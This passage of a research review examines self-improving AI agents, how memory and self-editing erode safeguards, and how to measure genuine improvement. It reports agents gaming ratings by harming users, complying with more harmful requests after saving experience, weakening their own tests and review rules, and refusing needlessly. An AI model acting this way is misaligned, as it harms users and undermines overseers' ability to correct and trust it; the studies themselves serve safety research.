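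Shao and colleagues also hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious of six models refused only 7.3% of 371 samples. Instructing it to check for safety raised this to 69.0%. For tools that agents write themselves, they recommend an automatic security scan and a fresh check at each reuse, but they tested neither. Their tool experiments show that saved tools are often unsafe, but without a before-and-after comparison, they can't show whether the tools or the agents became less safe over time.

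### Learning to please the rater

An agent that remembers its ratings can learn to seek good ratings even when this harms others. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of the agent's past actions and feedback, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models chose an action that had succeeded before but harmed the user or the organisation. Without the history, none of the models chose the harmful action. In one medical case, a user had been shot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered only reassurance and advice to breathe deeply.

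The researchers wrote these histories to create a conflict, so the 60% is not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use. They also simulated a customer-service agent over 100 rounds. It behaved safely until about round 60, when its safety collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and its memory then linked refunds with high ratings. This is closer to reward exploitation than to drift, because the rating rewarded the change. The timing is approximate, since the researchers tested the agent only every ten rounds, on ten requests each time.

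The instruction to treat memories as references reduced harmful choices in such cases from 71.8% to 51.4% on average.

### Harmless experience and harmful requests

Memory can weaken safeguards even without ratings or harmful tasks. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents built on seven models save experience only from harmless tasks, such as using websites and doing simulated household chores, and then gave them harmful requests. The table shows the share of these requests that four of the agents carried out.

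| Model | Browser, before | Browser, after | Household, before | Household, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% | 50.0% | 21.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% | 23.0% | 30.1% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% | 61.0% | 24.5% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0% | 77.0% | 15.6% | 21.2% |

The browser test has only 100 requests, so chance may explain part of any single increase. But all seven models became less safe on both of these tests and on a third, where the increases ranged from 1.8 to 6.7 points.

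Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to the saved experience, which covers how to complete tasks but includes little about when to refuse them. Annotators examined cases in which the memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most involved either a general procedure, such as opening something and placing an object inside, or an action that is dangerous only in some settings, such as lighting a fire.

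In the remaining cases (18% to 39% of the household ones), the memory mainly helped the agent produce an answer in the right format. The agent had previously been safe in these cases partly because it failed at the task, so some of the measured decline reflects greater competence rather than a weaker inclination to refuse.

GPT-4o carried out 51% of the harmful browser requests with memory, but 38% when the researchers replaced the memory with equally long general instructions, so a longer prompt did not explain the effect. Retrieving more memories at a time made the agents less safe, although each memory was harmless by itself.

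Deployed agents also receive harmful requests and may save how they handled them. When the memory included attempts in which the agent had complied, the agent became steadily less safe. Including refusals largely prevented this decline, but the agent then succeeded at fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it refused too often. Storing more refusals therefore reduces harmful compliance but increases needless refusals, unless the agent can tell when a past refusal applies.

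### Why a capability test misses these losses

A capability test measures whether an agent completes its tasks, and most of those tasks give it no reason to refuse or ask permission. Suppose the bug-fixing agent's instructions tell it to ask before changing a live database, but none of its practice bugs involves one. An edit that drops this instruction would not change the score. If some of the bugs involved a live database, dropping the instruction might raise the score, because the agent would no longer stop to ask.

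If each accepted edit has a 3% chance of removing a given line, that line has only about a 30% chance of surviving 40 edits. When a loop loses a useful lesson, its score falls, so it may recover the lesson. Losing a safeguard that isn't tested doesn't lower the score, so nothing prompts the loop to restore it.

Average scores can also hide losses of capability. According to *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), severe losses tend to occur in a small number of runs, so the average can rise while one agent gets much worse.

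### Fixed tests and their coverage

Adding safety tests to the admission rule helps the loop keep its safeguards, but only those that the tests cover. *Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how much coverage matters for ordinary skills. Its system writes eight tests for each skill from its past successes and failures. Some check the answer, while others check the steps, such as whether the agent removed duplicate passages before ranking them. A changed skill has to pass before it replaces the old one, and the model gets up to three chances to repair it.

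On one benchmark, this cut the loss of performance on old tasks from 18.7 to 7.3 points but lowered performance on new tasks by 1.5 points. An accepted change harmed a task 4% of the time if the tests covered that task, and 18% of the time if they did not.

A test suite also goes out of date as the agent's work changes. A suite that stayed fixed covered 71% of the old tasks, while one that the system refreshed every 50 rounds covered 86%. But the tests should not change during a repair. When the system wrote new tests to suit each attempted repair, 24% of the accepted repairs made old tasks worse, compared with 9% when the tests stayed the same.

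*DoppelVet* (2026) compares each new version with its predecessor. Over ten generations, harmful updates got through in 47.4% of runs under the original acceptance policy and in 0.9% under DoppelVet. No run with DoppelVet ended less safe than it began, and DoppelVet kept about 90% of the opportunities for safe improvement. Its ability to recognise harmful updates varied by setting, with scores from 0.69 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

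Comparing each version only with the previous one can miss a slow decline. A fall of 25 points over 500 steps, like the one in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, averages 0.05 points per step, which is far too small for a practical test to detect. Designers should therefore also compare new versions with the starting agent.

Stricter checks also make the loop miss some improvements. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, safeguards halved the share of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2%, but caused the loop to miss 16.5% of improvements.

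### Protected text

A designer can put important text where the loop can't edit it, which should prevent the rule loss that Guo and colleagues found. They suggest protecting the items a model would not write on its own, but they did not test this.

Protected text can lose its effect when the loop adds other text around it. In the experiments on harmless experience, the added memories made the agents less safe even though the model's weights and basic instructions had not changed. A protected safeguard therefore still needs testing with the agent's current memory loaded.

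Some controls can sit outside the agent. *Ouroboros* (2026) describes a coding agent that edits its own core program and could weaken its prompts, tests and review rules. It could also switch to a different model, which might refuse fewer harmful requests. The system therefore has a spending cap outside the agent and a separate channel for its operator. These limits still work if the agent's instructions drift, but they restrict only the actions that someone thought to control.

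### Rolling back

Rollback returns an agent to an earlier version that passed its tests, but that result may no longer be valid. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that saves time by remembering whether a user has permission for an action and checking again only when the user's access token changes. The agent passes every test until the service starts letting a user's permission depend on another person's. That person can then withdraw permission without changing the user's token, so the agent relies on its saved answer and acts without permission.

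The researchers ran 48 searches with parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system, and introduced a change of this kind partway through. In 22 searches, an unsafe program still ranked first on the old scores even though the archive contained a correct one. When the researchers rescored the archive with up-to-date tests, all 48 selected programs passed. However, three of the 48 were still unsafe on independently written tests, so rescoring also depends on how much the tests cover.

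Rejecting bad changes is not enough if the current program is already unsafe. In 14 cases, the current program and both proposed replacements failed. Keeping the current program left an unsafe one running in all 14, while returning to the original restored safety each time. The original was also a better starting point for repairs. When the model tried to repair the same 42 failed programs by editing the failed version, 14 of the selected programs were still unsafe after six rounds, compared with one when it edited the original.

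The safest version of rollback in these experiments returned to an earlier program only if it passed the current tests, and paused the agent if no earlier program passed. It ended with correct programs and still cut running costs by more than 43%, not counting the cost of testing. The tasks were controlled, with a correct original program and clear rules about permission, both of which many agents lack.

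Neither rollback nor deleting a lesson undoes what the agent has already done, and copies of a bad lesson may remain in other agents' memories. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* therefore advises that any claim of recovery should state its scope.

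## Measuring whether a loop improves itself

A loop's score can rise even if the loop has found no generally useful improvement. The best agent may have scored well by chance, or it may use more computation than the first agent. Its changes may suit only the benchmark, or the gain may come from a better base model. Experimenters can run a control experiment for each explanation to measure how much of the rise it accounts for.

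| Rival explanation | Control | Sign that the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Luck in selection | Retest the chosen agent on fresh tasks | Its score falls |
| More computation | Give the starting agent the same budget for repeated attempts | The starting agent catches up |
| Tuning to the benchmark | Use held-out tasks of a different kind | The gain shrinks or disappears |
| Better base model | Run both agents on the same model, then swap in another | The starting agent does as well as the final one |

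### Eighty equally good agents

Suppose a loop produces 80 agents that all truly solve 40% of tasks, and scores each on 60 independent tasks. The standard error of each score is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 60) = 0.063

The highest of 80 such scores lies, on average, about 2.43 standard errors above the true rate, so the expected best score is

0.40 + 2.43 × 0.063 ≈ 0.55

Each agent has about a 1.3% chance of solving at least 33 of its 60 tasks, but the chance that at least one of the 80 agents does so is about 66%. If one does, the loop appears to have gained 15 points without any real improvement.

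A loop can seem to make steady progress even when none of its changes help. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate that a keep-if-better rule will accept an average of 4.2 out of 99 useless changes. If every agent is equally good, the tenth score still has a one in ten chance of being the highest so far, and the same pattern holds for every other score. Added up over the 99 changes, these chances give the average of 4.2.

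Retesting the winner on new tasks removes the bias, because its luck does not carry over. Its expected score is 40% again, and with 600 new tasks the standard error is only two points. But if the experimenter retests the top five agents on 60 tasks each and reports the best result, the bias returns and the expected result is about 47%. The experimenter can use the retest to choose the winner, but should then measure the score to report on another set of new tasks.

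Real loops usually give every agent the same tasks, which reduces the role of luck because tasks that nearly every agent solves, or nearly every agent fails, add little randomness to the comparison. Luck alone also cannot explain the largest gains. Eighty agents that each had a true success rate of 20% would have an expected best score of about 33%, but the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) reached 50% from that starting point.

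Selection luck does appear in practice, though. Chen and colleagues cite Athanor, an automated AI research system whose best candidates were evaluated again after selection. For 19 of the 23 candidates, the first score was higher than the average of the later scores.

### Computation, tuning and the base model

An evolved agent may score higher because it does more work on each task. If the starting agent solves 40% of tasks in one attempt, it would solve 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, with three independent attempts and a perfect way of choosing among them. Real attempts tend to fail on the same tasks, and agents choose imperfectly, so the actual figure would be lower. A fair comparison still needs to allow both agents the same amount of work per task.

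To test whether the loop was worthwhile, an experimenter should compare it with another method that uses the same amount of compute, such as a larger search with the original agent. Chen and colleagues point out that giving both methods the same number of candidates does not make their compute equal, since one may use more tokens or training per candidate.

Gains are often smaller on held-out tasks than on practice tasks. The Mendel Gödel Machine's best Polyglot agent gained about 42 points on its practice tasks but only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two other coding benchmarks, so only part of the improvement carried over. The agent evolved by the Huxley-Gödel Machine lost 3.4 points on one of those two benchmarks. In tests of RRSI, a method for evolving scaffolds, the version without safeguards against overfitting had the highest practice score, 92.8, but averaged 40.3 on unfamiliar benchmarks,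 within a point of the original scaffold's average.

New tasks are not enough if the same flawed judge scores them. Let b be the amount by which the judge used in the search overrates an agent, and λ the share of this bias that the final judge has too. Chen and colleagues show that, on average, the final test overstates the true gain by

λ × [b(final agent) − b(starting agent)]

Suppose the search teaches an agent to write long answers, which raise its score by ten undeserved points. If the final judge has half as strong a bias toward long answers, the measured gain will be five points too high. In one study, a model's own judge passed 72% of its answers at first and 94% later, while the share that exactly matched the hidden correct answers stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same errors, so using a different judge may not make the evaluation independent.

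The base model matters most in comparisons between systems. Swapping the model in the DGM's unimproved agent raised its Polyglot score slightly more than 80 rounds of self-editing had. A loop that can choose its own model, as MetaShare's could, may also raise its score just by switching models.

Many studies lack these controls. Chen and colleagues reviewed 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. They found that 60% tested the result on tasks that were not used for selection, 37% compared it with a method given an equal budget, and 22% evaluated at least two complete runs of the loop. An AI assistant did much of the classification. In a random sample that people checked, the share that tested on unused tasks was 45%, and the share that evaluated at least two complete runs was 14%.

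### What SWE-bench Verified can still show

SWE-bench Verified leaves less room to detect improvement than it used to. Self-improving agents scored above 70% with earlier models, so a loop that starts with a stronger model may have little left to gain. Errors in the tests also matter more at high scores. If 11% of the repairs that pass the tests are wrong, an agent that scores 75% has correctly solved about 67% of the tasks, and a gain of a few points could come entirely from more wrong repairs that pass.

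The model may also have seen the test's answers in training (contamination), because the bugs come from public projects whose repairs are online. In a loop around a frozen model, memorised repairs help the first agent as well as the last, so they don't automatically create a gain. But a better tool for finding files could lead the model to code whose repair it remembers, and that part of the gain would not carry over to a private project.

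Saturation does not undermine the DGM's rise from 20% to 50%, because it began far from the ceiling and used the same model throughout. Small differences, such as the HGM's two-task lead over the DGM, are much less reliable, and a high score is weak evidence of how well an agent will handle unfamiliar software. Newer experiments often use SWE-bench Pro instead, but two loops have already raised an agent's score on 60 of the benchmark's tasks from 60% to about 87% or 88%, so it may soon have little room for improvement too.

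### Better agents and better improvers

All of these controls concern the final agent. In their November 2026 roadmap, *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu and colleagues argue that producing stronger agents does not show that the improver has become stronger. They also want experimenters who compare an old and a new improver from the same starting system to use independent tasks and to report separately the resources used to build the new improver.

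Two improvers can be compared fairly only if they start from the same system, because systems with equal scores can differ in how easily they improve. Suppose agents A and B both score zero, A because it lacks a needed skill and B because it writes its answers in the wrong format. Any improver would add 0.1 to A's score and 0.8 to B's. If the old improver works on A and the new one on B, the new one looks eight times as good, although the two are equally effective.

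For the same reason, running the loop once with a fixed improver and once with a changing one is not enough to show that the improver got better. The DGM experiment made this comparison, with the first agent writing every change in the fixed run. This comparison shows whether letting the improver change helps over a whole run, but the two runs soon have different agents to improve. Chen and colleagues found that 23 of 26 studies claiming a better improver made some related comparison, but only four used identical starting points and matched budgets.

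### Hyperagents

The system in *Hyperagents* combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. The two form one editable program around a frozen model. The system keeps an archive like the DGM's. In the main experiments, the agents could not change the tasks, the evaluation or the rule for choosing parents.

The researchers ran the system five times for 100 rounds, with practice tasks in paper review and in reward design for a simulated robot. On held-out tests, the median score rose from 0.0 to 0.710 for paper review and from 0.060 to 0.372 for reward design. When the original meta agent made every change, the scores were 0.0 and 0.213. A version of the DGM customised by hand for these tasks scored 0.590 and 0.348, not significantly worse than the new system.

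The meta agents had added ways to track performance and remember what they had learned. In one note, a meta agent wrote that version 55 was the most accurate at reviewing papers but too harsh, while version 64 was better balanced, and proposed combining their strengths.

To test whether such changes made a better improver, the researchers moved the evolved agents to a new area, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each meta agent, let it create up to 50 new task agents and measured

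imp@50 = test score of the best new task agent − test score of the starting task agent

They picked the best new agent on separate validation tasks. The table gives medians over five runs.

| Carried over from the earlier run | imp@50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

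Comparing runs that carry over only the meta agent with runs that carry over nothing properly tests the improver, because both kinds of run start with the same task agent. Chen and colleagues had excluded *Hyperagents* from their short list because its transfer experiment moved both agents together. The version of *Hyperagents* dated 3 November 2026 separates them, and nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent.

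Some of the evolved meta agent's advantage may come from fixing the output format, since the original task agent scored zero at grading because its output was in the wrong format. Producing the same number of new agents may also take more resources with one meta agent than with the other. But a meta agent that can fix an unfamiliar task's interface, when the original meta agent usually couldn't in 50 attempts, is still a better improver in a useful sense.

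### AIDE²: a research agent that rewrites its own code

Srikanth and colleagues tested AIDE², the loop whose later agents exploited their visible scores less often. In its inner level, a research agent receives some code and a visible score, and tries to improve the code within a fixed dollar budget. In its outer level, another agent rewrites the research agent's code, and the loop keeps the rewrite if the research agent's solutions then do better on hidden data.

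In the main run, the loop tried 99 rewrites over eight days and accepted seven. The research agent's average hidden score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The outer agent, the selection rule, the tasks, the budgets and both language models stayed fixed.

The fixed budget largely rules out extra spending as the explanation. One accepted change replaced the full history in the prompt with a short summary, which made a typical prompt about 50 times shorter on two benchmarks. The agent could then take more steps for the same money. Another change divided the search among five strategies, such as cautious edits and complete rewrites, instead of always refining the best solution.

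The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence of improvement by itself. Under Chen and colleagues' assumptions, a loop with no real improvements would accept seven or more of 99 rewrites about 11% of the time. Two further runs accepted only two and four rewrites. Tests on four held-out benchmarks are more convincing. On each, the final agent beat the first one and matched or beat the engineers' agent. One benchmark, on weather forecasting, was unlike anything in the search, though it consisted of a single task with three runs. The agent accepted at step 47 did better than the final agent on two of the four benchmarks, so the later changes did not help everywhere.

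Srikanth and colleagues then tested whether the research agent had become a better improver. They had two outer agents try to improve the agent from step 47. One was a copy of that agent, and the other was the engineers' agent, which had driven the original run. After three runs of 50 steps each, the averages were 0.780 with the evolved agent as the outer agent and 0.782 with the engineers' agent. The evolved agent got close to its final level in about 20 steps instead of 40, but the runs varied too much for the researchers to call it more efficient. They describe the result as inconclusive.

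### Do the gains accelerate?

In most of the longer experiments, the gains shrink from round to round, although a better improver could make them compound by making each round more productive than the last. One system that Chen and colleagues cite, ECG-RSI, gained an average of 13.07 points on seven outside benchmarks in its first round, 3.01 in the second and 0.38 in the third, when its scores on three of the benchmarks fell. Another, DataFoundry, did best after two rounds, and its score on finance tasks then fell from 66.1 to 58.3.

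The most informative sequence of results comes from *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that can change its training data, scaffold and weights, and the policies that guide those changes. Liu and colleagues report that, from the same starting system, the updated improver added 7.2 points in the second round and the original added 4.9. After five rounds, the total gains were 26.2 and 20.7 points respectively, but the gain per round declined with both.

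Shrinking gains don't prove that the improver has stopped getting better, because scores have a ceiling. An agent whose score rises from 40% to 70% has halved its failures. Halving them again adds only 15 points, even though the remaining failures are probably harder to remove. A fairer measure is the time and money each successive improver needs to achieve the same gain from the same starting agent.

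The best evidence that compounding has begun comes from comparisons of this kind. *Hyperagents* produced a meta agent that was far better at improving an unfamiliar task agent. The updated improver in *MetaRSI / RSI2* led by 2.3 points in the second round and by 5.5 points in total after five rounds, so its advantage lasted. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* describes a similar result for SpecRSI, where the updated improver added 6.9 points to the same system and the original added 5.7. Chen and colleagues also list two studies that applied several generations of improver to one starting point and found that the updated ones did better, though neither reported equal budgets.

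These results support the claim that a loop can improve its improver. For gains to compound, that advantage must also keep producing further improvement, and the evidence for this is much weaker. When the hyperagents continued to edit themselves for 200 rounds on mathematics grading, those with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those without it reached 0.610, a difference that was not significant. Earlier experience gave them a faster start but perhaps not a better result. In *MetaRSI / RSI2*, the updated improver's lead grew by only about a point per round, except in the second round. AIDE² found no clear advantage for its evolved agent. STOP, an early system that rewrites its own code-improving program, produced a better improver with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

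Wu, Xu and colleagues reach much the same judgement in their September 2026 survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*. They conclude that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later ones, but that research has not established "unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement". *Hyperagents* acknowledges similar limits in its own results. The evidence favours this view, but most of these loops kept their models, tasks and selection rules fixed, so they could not show what a less restricted loop would do.

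A direct test would apply several successive improvers to the same starting agents and check whether each improves on the last by a growing margin. Testing five generations of AIDE²'s outer agent, with three runs of 50 steps each, would take 750 steps. At the speed of the main run, that is about 60 days if the runs are done one after another. The test might also need more runs, because three per agent were too few to tell apart the two agents that Srikanth and colleagues compared.
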